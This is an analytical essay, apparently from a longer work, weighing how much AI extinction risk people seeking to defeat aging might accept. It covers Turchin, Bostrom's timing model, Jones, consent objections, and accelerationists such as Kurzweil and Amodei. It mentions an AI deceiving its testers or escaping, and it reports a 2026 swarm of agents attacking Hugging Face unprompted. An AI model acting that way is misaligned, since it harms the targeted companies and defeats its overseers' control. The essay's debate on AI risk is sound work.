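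Turchin suggests that narrow AI might give a country this advantage by locating all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, finding the codes that disable them, or planning a nuclear war as a program plans a game of Go. He compares this to the machine that Alan Turing built to break the German Enigma cipher, which gave the Allies knowledge that their enemies didn't know they had. The winning country might not have to fight, because it could demand that the others surrender and admit inspectors. Turchin concedes that it might first need to show convincingly that it could disarm them.

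Even a country with such an advantage might not be sure of it. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the secret of the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, which left the Americans unsure how far ahead they were. So Turchin would have the intelligence agency find out everything about its rivals first. He also expected any advantage to be temporary, perhaps a year at most, which would leave very little time to build a worldwide police force.

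A LessWrong reader who had worked in cryptography agreed that the National Security Agency was decades ahead of public research in codes. But he thought this came from hiring pure mathematicians, while Turchin had suggested it came from absorbing what academics published. Turchin asked whether the agency was also decades ahead in AI, in which case it should be close to AGI, and if not, why it was missing the opportunity. The reader said he had no reason to think it was ahead, since it was still looking for mathematicians and not for people who could build AI.

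Turchin called his solution "dangerous but realistic", though the danger is clearer than the realism. A country about to lose its ability to retaliate has a strong reason to strike first, so the plan raises the chance of nuclear war in order to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. In a rough calculation, nearly all of the plan's benefit comes from the guess that fifty years of research would make superintelligence safe. Suppose that guess is right, that gaining control has a one in five chance of destroying civilization, and that the police then keep the peace for fifty years while other dangers continue at Ord's rate. Humanity's chance of survival would be about 76 percent, compared with 50 percent if somebody built superintelligence now. But Turchin's paper assumes that research wouldn't make superintelligence safe, so the police could never stand down. If an average of one team a century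 got past them, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall below 50 percent within seventy years.

Governments could also misuse a system that watches everyone, and Turchin lists corruption, a mafia state and private use by officials among the obstacles. An immortalist can further object that a permanent ban on superintelligence would probably prevent cryonically frozen people from being revived.

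### Early dates and quick bans

Turchin wrote the first version of his paper on AI timelines at the end of 2018. The reviewers asked him to remove his concrete predictions because they feared that some states would pursue AI harder if they thought it was close. The journal *Futures* published the paper in 2019 under a milder title. In 2021 he released a new version with the dates and a more alarming title, arguing that states had already committed themselves to pursuing AI and that others had published similar forecasts. Whether or not he was right, the reviewers' concern applies to the whole debate, because a warning that AGI may come soon can persuade some readers to slow down and others to hurry.

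Turchin argued that safety researchers should not plan around the median forecast, the date by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving. If they expect to be ready only by then, there is a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives first. Similarly, an engineer inspecting a bridge needs to know the earliest date it might collapse, not the median date. Turchin therefore looked for the earliest plausible date for AGI, which he defined as the date by which it has a 10 percent chance of arriving, and concluded that this was before 2030.

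He had several reasons for the early date. Budgets and specialized chips were giving AI researchers computing power comparable to a human brain's, and neural networks were improving quickly every year. In polls, experts gave the early date roughly a 10 percent chance. His other two arguments were more speculative. Some models of civilization's growth over all of history reach infinity around 2025 to 2030. And if the number of people who think about AI doubles every five to ten years, most of them live near the end of AI research, so someone thinking about it now should expect the end to be about a decade away. These two arguments deserve little weight. A curve that fits the past can stop fitting at any time, and the second argument treats a person as a random choice from everyone who will ever think about AI, an assumption philosophers dispute. The trends in computing power and performance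 are much better evidence.

Turchin opposed an immediate ban on AI, even if AGI could arrive soon. He wrote that a quick attempt at a ban would probably fail and would damage the long-term work on making AI safe. He mentioned the physicist Adrian Kent's argument that even a very small risk of a global catastrophe is unacceptable. If AGI is equally likely to arrive on any day over the next decades, as the poll Turchin used roughly implies, the chance that it arrives tomorrow is 0.003 percent. That is too high by Kent's standard, but nobody could do anything useful about it by tomorrow.

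This argument is sensible for the immediate future but less convincing for the coming decade. Turchin also says that if AGI comes within a few years, there will be little or no time to develop a complete theory of AI safety, and people will have to look for other solutions. The slow work he wants to protect from a failed ban would therefore come too late in the early cases his paper is about, so a failed ban would do less harm there than he suggests. He may still be right that a ban would fail.

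Meanwhile, he was working on the letter to a future superintelligence that proto.life described in 2021. The letter uses five kinds of argument. It explains why cooperating with people would help the machine reach its own goals. It suggests that the machine may be in a simulation whose makers are testing its benevolence. It poses philosophical puzzles meant to make the machine stop. It proposes a "great universal deal", in which minds that have never met treat each other well because each expects the same from others. It also points out that human bodies contain few useful atoms, while living people could help the machine study how civilizations develop. Except for the puzzles, these arguments can work only if the superintelligence responds to reasons and hasn't already thought of them. Unlike the AI police, the letter costs almost nothing and does not interfere with any other plan.

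These were Turchin's proposals. Batin put his name to the book's case for speed and to the 2017 article, which advised against relying on early AGI, but the AI police and the letter were not joint projects. Batin's campaign for trials of existing drugs depends less on this dispute, and a slowdown in AI would, if anything, make those drugs more useful.

Calls to slow AI have usually asked for much less than the decades in these calculations. In March 2023 an open letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. In 2026 laboratories paused some of their own work, and there were new calls to slow down. On McAleese's figures, six months of additional safety research would lower the risk by half a percentage point, and six weeks by about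 a tenth of a point. His average may undervalue a pause that comes after engineers have found a specific fault, because a few weeks spent repairing it could be worth more than the same time spent on ordinary research. But the benefit to everyone else depends on what competitors do during those weeks. Pauses of this length hardly matter for Batin and Turchin's original worry, since at Ord's rate of other dangers, six months adds less than a twentieth of a point to the risk.

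## How much AI risk a cure for aging could justify

McAleese compares delay and speed for humanity as a whole. An individual, however, ages and may die while researchers are still making superintelligence safer. An immortalist therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of being killed by unsafe AI. With a few simplifying assumptions, this comparison takes a line or two of algebra.

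### Superintelligence now or never

Suppose that building superintelligence today would either kill everyone at once, with probability *p*, or cure aging. A person can expect *L* more years of life without superintelligence and *M* more years if aging is cured. Building it would give that person (1 − *p*)*M* more years on average, which is greater than *L* whenever *p* is below 1 − *L*/*M*. If *L* is 40 and *M* is 1,000, building it gives more years on average at any risk below 96 percent.

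Bostrom begins *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the same calculation, using 1,400 years instead of a thousand, and gets 97 percent. He arrives at 1,400 years by assuming that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, roughly that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries.

Doubts about whether superintelligence would cure aging in time don't lower the limit much. If a well-behaved superintelligence had only a one in ten chance of doing so, and the person otherwise lived out his forty years, *M* would average 136 years and the limit would be 71 percent. The limit falls to a third only if a well-behaved superintelligence adds no more than twenty years on average.

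Hardly anyone would accept a 95 percent chance of death on these terms. One reason the formula allows such a high risk is that it counts every year of life equally, however many years a person already has. On that assumption, a person should be indifferent to a coin toss that either kills them now or doubles their remaining life, and a small bonus should persuade them to take the bet. Bostrom concedes that few people would take it, even for an extra $10,000.

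One can repair this by letting each additional year count for less. Studies in health economics suggest that the value people put on a length of life rises roughly as its 0.74th power. Using that estimate lowers the limit only from 96 to 91 percent, because a thousand years is still worth almost eleven times as much as forty. Valuing each year 3 percent less than the one before lowers it to 44 percent. But at that rate a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year today, and someone who valued the future that way would have little reason to be an immortalist.

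The formula also does not account for other people. Suppose one machine has a 95 percent chance of killing everybody and a 5 percent chance of giving everybody a thousand years of life. Another is certain to kill 95 percent of people and give the rest a thousand years each. The formula gives the same answer for both, since both raise the average length of life. Most people would call using the second machine mass murder, and it is hard to see why using the first should be much better just because nobody knows in advance whether anyone will survive.

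### Now or in ten years

"Never" is also the wrong alternative for most people who want caution, because they would accept superintelligence once it was safer. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe now, *p*₁ the risk after a wait, and *q* the chance that a person dies while waiting. If he waits, he has to survive both the wait and the launch, so launching now gives him the better chance of reaching the cure only if

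1 − *p*₀ > (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*₁).

Suppose ten years of research would cut the risk from 20 percent to 5, though whether it could is a separate question. Based on worldwide mortality, these are the chances at each age of reaching a cure that arrives with superintelligence:

| Age now | Dies during the ten years | Reaches the cure if launch is now | Reaches the cure if launch is in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
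| 40 | 3% | 80% | 92% |
| 60 | 15% | 80% | 81% |
| 80 | 60% | 80% | 38% |

Waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of dying during the wait exceeds (*p*₀ − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₁), here about 16 percent. A person reaches that threshold shortly after sixty, so the forty-year-old should wait and the eighty-year-old should not, although they agree on all the facts.

A person could also prefer to wait less than the full ten years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) puts the best launch date for humanity at the point where the proportional yearly gain in safety no longer exceeds the yearly risk from other dangers. For an individual, the other danger is his own yearly risk of dying. If research lowers the risk of a bad launch from 20 percent by 1.5 points a year, the chance of a good launch rises from 80 to 81.5 percent in the first year, a relative gain of about 1.9 percent.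 That exceeds a sixty-year-old's risk of dying, about 1 percent, but his risk keeps rising and overtakes the gain after about six years. Launching then would give him an 82 percent chance of living to see a good launch, slightly better than launching now or after ten years. For people older than about sixty-seven, waiting doesn't improve the odds.

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and argued that selfish actors should accept higher risks. As a result, safety research can make the world more dangerous. Suppose someone who would accept a risk of up to 96 percent controls a superintelligence with a 99 percent risk, and leaves it switched off. If a new technique lowers the risk to 90 percent, he switches it on, exposing the world to a danger it did not face while the machine was off.

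### Ordinary years and cryonics

A person who waits also lives his ordinary years in the meantime, even if the launch then goes wrong. If *W* is the average number of years he lives during the wait, waiting is worth *W* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*₁)*M*. *W* is about nine years for a sixty-year-old and about seven for an eighty-year-old, which makes little difference when a successful launch is worth a thousand years. The eighty-year-old can expect 800 years from launching now and about 387 from waiting. Waiting would be better for him only if the cure gave him less than about seventeen more years of life.

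Cryonics makes waiting less risky, because a person who dies before the launch may still benefit from it. If a frozen person has a chance *c* of revival after a successful launch, the chance of reaching the cure by waiting becomes (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *q* + *qc*). If *c* is about 10 percent, as Turchin estimates, the eighty-year-old's chance rises from 38 to 44 percent, still far below the 80 percent he would have with a launch now. The age above which hurrying gives a better chance rises by less than two years, to about sixty-two. With even odds of revival, it rises to about seventy. The eighty-year-old would need to put his chance of revival at 74 percent before he preferred to wait.

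Someone already frozen loses little by waiting another ten years, as long as his cryonics company and civilization last. The immortalists who trust cryonics most should therefore be the most patient about AI, but in practice they often want both cryonics and AI as soon as possible.

### Safety before speed, with an exception

None of this would matter to someone who wanted to maximize total well-being over all time. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-point better chance of settling them is worth about a hundredth of that time. By the same reasoning, cutting the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent would justify a wait of 150 million years, and the deaths of everyone now alive would be a tiny part of the loss.

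But in the same article Bostrom made an exception for people who hold a "person-affecting" view, in which only people who exist or will exist anyway count. On this view, failing to create future people is no loss to anyone. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy the settled galaxies, people alive today would each lose about forty years of life to extinction, on average. Bostrom thought this a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease, important but not enough to override all other concerns.

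Bostrom added that technology might let some existing people survive long enough to benefit, and that forecasters had been wrong too often to justify putting the chance below, say, 1 percent. If those people could then live for perhaps billions of years, they would have an enormous amount to gain even at such odds, but only if both they and humanity survived. Someone who cared only about existing people would therefore have to balance deaths from old age against the risk of extinction. Bostrom had described the immortalists' problem nine years before Batin and Turchin's book, but he didn't say where the balance lay until 2026.

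### Economic growth and longer lives

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that makes its economy grow much faster but might wipe the society out in any year. According to SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, he found that people with one standard attitude to risk would accept a one in three chance of extinction over forty years for a fifty-fold increase in consumption. If the risk doubled, they would not run the AI at all.

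The jump from forty years to none follows from how much a year of life is worth. Suppose that in a rich country it is worth about six times a year's consumption, a common sort of estimate. If an AI adds 10 percent a year to consumption and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the expected loss of life is worth 6 percent of a year's consumption, less than the gain, so the AI is worth running. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to additional goods. After forty years, when they are about fifty times richer, a year of life is worth ten times their consumption, the expected loss has reached 10 percent, and they should switch the AI off. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent from the start, so they never switch it on.

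This result depends on log utility, an attitude to risk in which each doubling of consumption is worth the same. Economists often assume more cautious attitudes, in which additional goods are worth less. The acceptable one-time risk then falls from about 33 percent to 2 percent or less, because almost no amount of extra consumption makes up for losing one's life.

People would accept more AI risk for longer life than for wealth alone, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra goods do. When Jones assumed that AI would also halve death rates, even cautious people were willing to accept a risk of about 25 percent. A selfish person has no reason to care whether he dies of cancer or because of AI, so he should want the lowest total risk of death. This supports the immortalists on an important point, since they never wanted superintelligence mainly to get rich.

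Halving death rates doubles life expectancy only if the risk of death is the same at every age, as it is in simple models. Since the real risk doubles about every eight years, halving it would add only about eight years of life. A forty-year-old could expect about forty-seven more years instead of thirty-nine, and the now-or-never limit for that gain is 17 percent. So the case for a large gamble depends on a cure that stops the risk of death from rising with age, and a much better version of today's medicine wouldn't be enough.

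### Bostrom's timing model

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when to develop superintelligence, rather than treating the decision as a choice between now and never. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading because a person can stay safe by refusing to play, but will die anyway if he refuses superintelligence. A heart patient may delay an operation until surgeons get better at it, but he risks a heart attack every day he waits.

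In the basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ before the launch, and they die at a much lower rate *m*₁ after a successful one. The wait that gives the most years of life on average is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *r* measures how fast the risk falls. If the logarithm is negative, the best time to launch is now. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to forty more years of life. The table gives the best wait if the risk falls by a tenth of its current level every year.

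| How people value their years | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and people are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

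With a starting risk of 5 percent, launching at once is best in all four rows. Faster progress shortens long waits because the work is finished sooner. Very slow progress can also shorten them, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If every year counts equally and the risk falls by only a hundredth of its level each year, launching immediately is best even with a starting risk of 50 percent.

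These waits are short largely because the model assumes a constant death rate. About 0.77 percent of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5 percent. Both figures are compatible with forty more years of life, because real people die at a low rate for decades and then at a high one, while the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year regardless of age. Far fewer people would therefore die during a wait of a few years than the model implies. Putting 0.77 percent into the formula lengthens the best wait at a starting risk of 20 percent from eight months to about eleven years. This figure is rough, because the death rate of the people now alive will rise slowly as they age, but it is much closer to the decade in the earlier example.

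Bostrom also assumes that researchers learn much faster once they have AGI to study. In his main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent a year for a year, and then much more slowly. At these rates, nearly half the risk is gone after sixteen months. If AGI is five years away and the risk would be 20 percent today, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, they would do best to get there at once and pause for about sixteen months. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

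Nobody has measured these rates of learning. If most of the useful safety research is possible only with the finished system, hurrying toward it makes sense. If the first such system can deceive its testers or escape, the period he relies on most may be the most dangerous one. He also assumes that whoever builds the system will be free to stop, though he lists many ways a pause could fail, including cheating by rival countries and a temporary ban that becomes permanent.

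Batin's campaign for geroprotectors fits this model well, since anything that lowers the death rate reduces the risk of dying during a delay. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that aging will slow by 90 percent within five years without AGI. They might then put off the launch for fifty years, during which their risk of dying would be lower than over ten years at present death rates. An effective drug against aging would therefore both help people live until superintelligence and give them a reason to let its builders work more slowly.

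### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom's main objection to Bostrom's paper is that a heart patient decides about his own operation, while a launch of superintelligence would risk the lives of 8.3 billion people, most of whom would never have heard the odds. He grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a total ban, which he thinks too strict, but he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum. He also doubts that people share the preferences in the model. He thinks the average person, if offered a thousand years of life at a 95, 20 or even 1 percent risk of extinction, would assume the questioner was on drugs.

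When a LessWrong commenter raised a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. A patient also benefits from knowing the odds before he decides. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison still lacks the patient's consent, which is what makes real surgery acceptable.

If everyone voted selfishly in the earlier example, waiting ten years would win easily, because launching at once is better only for people over about sixty, a small minority of the world's population. The old could object that the majority was condemning them without their consent, since waiting would cut an eighty-year-old's chance of the cure from 80 percent to 38 percent.

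His complaint has some force, but the majority's refusal to rescue him is different from a launch that exposes them to a one in five risk of death for his benefit. We don't normally let a dying man take a drug that has a 20 percent chance of killing his neighbors. Immortalists who test geroprotectors on themselves or join clinical trials have a much better claim to be left alone, because almost all of the risk is theirs.

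Bostrom's strongest reply is that many ethical views give extra weight to people who are doing badly. The old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from a gamble and the least time to wait for better odds, so giving them priority favors an earlier launch of advanced AI. Bostrom rejects the objection that a person of eighty has already had a full life and a child has not, as an immortalist presumably would. He argues that old people's lives seem complete to others mainly when illness has made them hard. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

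But priority has to be very strong to change the result in the example. About 8 percent of people alive today would die over ten years at the present rate. On average, 87 percent of those alive today would reach the cure after a ten-year wait, compared with 80 percent if the launch were now. So even someone who counted only existing people, and counted them all equally, should wait.

### Children and people not yet born

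Concern for his family can change whether an old man should want AI launched now. Suppose he is eighty, has a child of fifty and three grandchildren of twenty, and cares about each of them as much as himself. If the launch is now, each of the five has an 80 percent chance of reaching the cure, so he can expect four of them to reach it. If the launch is in ten years, his own chance is 38 percent, his child's is about 89 and each grandchild's is about 95, for an expected total of 4.1. He should therefore wait, but if he had only two grandchildren, he should prefer the launch now.

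Bostrom argues that such feelings roughly cancel out, because the young also love their parents and grandparents. He may be right that they don't change the population average by much, but they do change what a particular person should want, and they weaken the idea that the old as a group would favor haste.

The model leaves out people not yet born. Haggstrom objects that he cares about future generations and the paper does not account for this. A LessWrong commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on any faint chance of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago. The commenter also suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. Most would surely call it a catastrophe, even though it would not harm the health or shorten the life of anyone now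 alive.

Bostrom answered that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex morality, and that he thinks it is worth working out what follows from each part. Another commenter defended the view by saying that most people plan for themselves and their families and few are moved by distant generations. This is probably true of how people spend their money, but a gamble that might end humanity is different, because even a small concern for future people counts for a great deal when there could be so many of them.

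Suppose an immortalist values the whole future of humanity after his own time as much as two hundred years of his own life. Catastrophe would cost him those years too. In the now-or-never case, if humanity would survive without superintelligence, refusing is worth 40 + 200 = 240 years and accepting is worth (1 − *p*) × (1,000 + 200) years, so the limit on acceptable risk falls from 96 to 80 percent. If he values that future as much as a thousand years of his own life, the limit is 48 percent, and at ten thousand years it is about 9 percent.

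### What nobody knows about the risk

All of these results depend on estimates of *p*, which range from a few percent to near certainty, but some are less sensitive to the estimate than others. If ten years of research would bring the risk down to 5 percent, a forty-year-old should wait as long as the present risk is above about 8 percent, and an eighty-year-old should hurry as long as it is below about 62 percent. Any estimate between those limits, a roughly sevenfold range, therefore leads each of them to the same choice.

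How much research lowers the risk matters more and is at least as hard to estimate. If the risk starts at 20 percent, ten years of research need to lower it by only 2.5 points to make waiting worthwhile for the forty-year-old. For the sixty-year-old, the answer depends on whether those ten years leave a risk of 5 percent or 6. No one can estimate the danger of a machine that doesn't exist that precisely, so the formula can't settle the question at his age.

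Not knowing the risk is also a reason to learn more before launching. Bostrom models this with a system whose risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent. Researchers test the system repeatedly, and more dangerous systems fail more often. If AGI is five years away and safety work before then is slow, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20 to 17 percent. The benefit is modest because the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, the difference that matters most to middle-aged people.

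The models can also contain errors that are harder to spot. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause and published a table of the best pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had produced local optima instead of the best solutions overall. The corrected version favored a pause in some cases where the original had not.

Whoever launches a superintelligence will also be choosing for people of different ages and attitudes to risk. According to the SIEPR article, Jones observes that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate far more risk than the average person. A founder over sixty who sincerely puts the risk at 20 percent and wants to live for a thousand years could do this calculation correctly and conclude that the launch should happen now, even though most of the people he was putting at risk would do better to wait.

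## Accelerationists who want to defeat death

Few people who call for faster AI argue as that founder would. Many expect AI to be fairly safe, so they don't see speeding it up as a gamble and think slowing it down would only delay cures. Others agree that AI might kill everyone, but they expect to die of old age otherwise and would rather take the chance. Some people who want to live forever just as badly think they have the most reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would end their hope of doing so. All these groups share the Russian immortalists' goal but disagree about how large the danger is, whether waiting would reduce it, and how much they stand to lose.

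### Kurzweil and the optimists

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil aims never to die, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025). In 1999 he forecast that computers would match human intelligence in every domain by 2029, and he expects people to merge with AI around 2045. Time wrote in 2024 that he reportedly took 80 pills a day to improve his chances of living that long. He estimates that medical research now gives people back about four months of life for each year they age, and that AI will raise this to more than twelve months.

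Kurzweil is 78. At worldwide mortality rates, a person of that age has about an 85 percent chance of being alive in 2029, 31 percent in 2039 and 9 percent in 2045. Yet he argues mainly that a pause would be a bad tool, rather than that he may not live long enough to wait. *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023) explains why he hadn't signed that year's open letter. He found the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague and thought that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies and countries that didn't. He also wanted to address the signers' worries in a more tailored way that would not hold up research in medicine and other fields. Someone who thought AI extremely dangerous could agree with him about the vagueness and the competition.

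He differs from the cautious in how he sees the danger. In a 2017 Fortune interview, he called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "potentially existential risks", but he compared technology to fire, which kept people warm and also burned down their houses. In 2024 he told Time that we haven't encountered any risk that would "doom humanity". This is true but not very reassuring, since nobody would be left to look back on such a risk. The comparison with fire has a similar gap, because people whose house burns down usually have neighbors who can help them rebuild, while nobody would be left to help after an extinction.

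Kurzweil's optimism about AI also depends on dates, and his dates for medicine have a poor record. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of him, he expected in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. He now expects longevity escape velocity by 2029. 24tv.ua's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a Ukrainian news report from November 2026, contrasts this forecast with the work of S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist in Chicago who calls escape velocity "voodoo demography". He and his colleagues studied eight countries with some of the world's longest-lived people, along with Hong Kong and the United States. In the eight countries and Hong Kong, life expectancy at birth rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, or about 2.7 months a year, and the gains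 mostly slowed over the period. Kurzweil could reply that AI will break this trend, but it would have to transform medicine within about three years, and even a treatment that appeared by 2029 might take decades to prove.

The movement called effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is more hostile to caution than Kurzweil is and much less interested in death. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, started it to counter the "degrowth and doomer movements", according to Lonsdale in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Breland (2024), in *Merchants of Death*, describes an ideology that considers profit-driven innovation morally good and wants nothing to get in its way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The slow death of the accelerationist* asked whether the movement had ever been more than a demand for an unregulated technology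 industry. Mindplex's *At All Costs*, a critical essay on the movement, lists death with pollution and war among the problems that people hope AI will solve, but the aims it describes are abundance, energy and ever more intelligence.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the clearest case of someone close to the movement who defends AI on the grounds that it will prevent deaths. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, he wrote that slowing AI will cost lives, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is a form of murder. His examples include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, all of which one can want to prevent without wanting to live forever. Andreessen had also dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity as a category error, so he saw almost no risk to weigh against the lives saved.

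An immortalist should be wary of this alliance for another reason. An early statement of the movement's principles, which Verdon helped write, says that the movement, unlike transhumanism, has no particular allegiance to biological life. A future full of intelligence could satisfy that principle even if everyone now alive were dead, but someone who wants to be there himself would consider it a complete failure.

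### Missing the cutoff

The fear of dying just before aging is cured is easiest to find on internet forums, where people state it openly. One writer, who studied molecular biology before turning to computer science, thinks the body's chemistry is far too complex for unaided humans to understand any time soon. The writer's grandfather, born in 1918, had no chance of living to see a cure, and the writer's father is probably too old. The writer therefore wants humanity to make superintelligence its common project, and hopes to convince people early because each year of indifference means more people will die before the cure arrives.

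In the same post, the writer is pessimistic about how superintelligence will turn out and wants safety as well as speed, but argues against a long slowdown. They reason that, for people alive today, some chance at immortality is better than certain death from old age. Nuclear war could also end civilization during the wait, and less scrupulous countries might not wait at all.

The argument from certain death works only against very long delays, such as the slowdown the writer has in mind, which might last thousands of years. It is much weaker against a ten-year delay, since a forty-year-old should wait that long for even a modest gain in safety, according to the break-even calculations. Nuclear war and careless rivals are real dangers, but they also threaten people who expect to die at eighty, so they give immortalists in particular no reason to hurry.

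Another version of the argument treats AGI as a bet in which its builders risk dying a few decades early for a chance to live for centuries. The loss looks small only on the assumption that they would die anyway without AGI, and people who otherwise agree about the danger disagree about that assumption. In one exchange, an advocate of caution argued that people now alive would have a better chance of reaching two hundred if nobody ever built AGI, because specialized programs like AlphaFold could deliver the medicine without the danger. An aging researcher replied that without AGI the chance rounds to zero. Another participant, asked what AGI could do that such programs and a skilled scientist could not, guessed that it would know which questions to ask. But a human-level AGI would not be much better at this than a good scientist, and a far more capable one would be more dangerous.

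Even a superintelligence would have to wait for trials of a treatment for aging. *A mini-rant about AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that programs that write text or make pictures improved quickly partly because anyone can judge their output, while a treatment for aging gives no such quick feedback. If this makes the cure slow to arrive, the old or ill people who are most tempted to gamble on faster AI would benefit least if the gamble succeeded.

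### Istvan's worry about the order of events

Zoltan Istvan is an American transhumanist who ran for president in 2016 and toured the country in a bus shaped like a coffin. He wants to defeat death as much as Kurzweil does. Batin and colleagues had treated early AGI as the lucky case, but Istvan worries that AGI will arrive before life extension.

His worry makes sense for someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone. If life extension came first, people could wait for safer AI without dying in the meantime. They would also have centuries to lose, which might make them more careful. If AGI comes first, people have to decide about it when many of them have little time left, and a mistake kills them before they have had any extra years.

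People can't freely choose whether life extension or AGI comes first. Holding back AGI until life extension works means relying on human researchers with narrower tools, and if the aging researcher in that exchange is right, everyone now alive would die before they succeeded. A young person can accept some of this risk, but an average sixty-year-old has only a 3 percent chance of living another forty years. If ordinary medicine took that long, he would almost certainly die waiting under Istvan's preferred order. He might still choose that order for his children's sake, but he could no longer expect it to make him immortal.

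### Laboratory heads who promise cures

Some people who run AI laboratories have made forecasts that come close to promising immortality. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within a decade or so. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that wants to add ten healthy years to human life. Years earlier he had paid a $10,000 deposit to a startup that planned to preserve brains for later uploading, an idea similar to some of Turchin's. In 2023 both men signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so they can't claim, as Andreessen does, that there is nothing to fear.

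Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, started out as a biologist looking for better treatments for diseases, some of which had affected his family and himself. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he moved to AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would eventually speed up this work more than anything else. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five or ten. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, after which escape velocity might follow, though he added that biology offered no guarantee. This is close to Turchin's relay race, with AI responsible for most of the stages.

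Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He has strong personal reasons to fear that cures will come too late, yet he asks the industry to slow down. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when there was not much to study, and compared it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

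Most people would lose little by waiting two years. At worldwide mortality rates, a person of Amodei's age, in his early forties, has about a 0.5 percent chance of dying in that time, while a person of Kurzweil's age has about a 10 percent chance. In the second essay, Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and says that its builders' choices change the odds. He thinks that extra time can make AI safer, so his hope for cures gives him a reason to get AI right as well as to build it quickly.

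Amodei is nevertheless a mixed case, because he also considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" and his company continues to build some of the most capable models. In November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. He called this an experiment and a small first step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is close to speechless at how small the offer is. He compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometers an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 85. If six more generations of models separate takeoff from dangerous abilities, as Häggström supposes, the waiting periods would add up to twelve weeks. That is far short of a year or two, though Amodei also wants legislation with real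 speed limits, and one company's waiting period was never going to provide the whole delay.

Other laboratory heads backed the September essay. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Altman agreeing that the industry needs to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said Amodei was right. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists Hassabis as another supporter. It also reports that President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins". Of these people, Trump most clearly wanted to hurry, and his reason had nothing to do with disease or death.

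### Whether hope about aging would make people more careful

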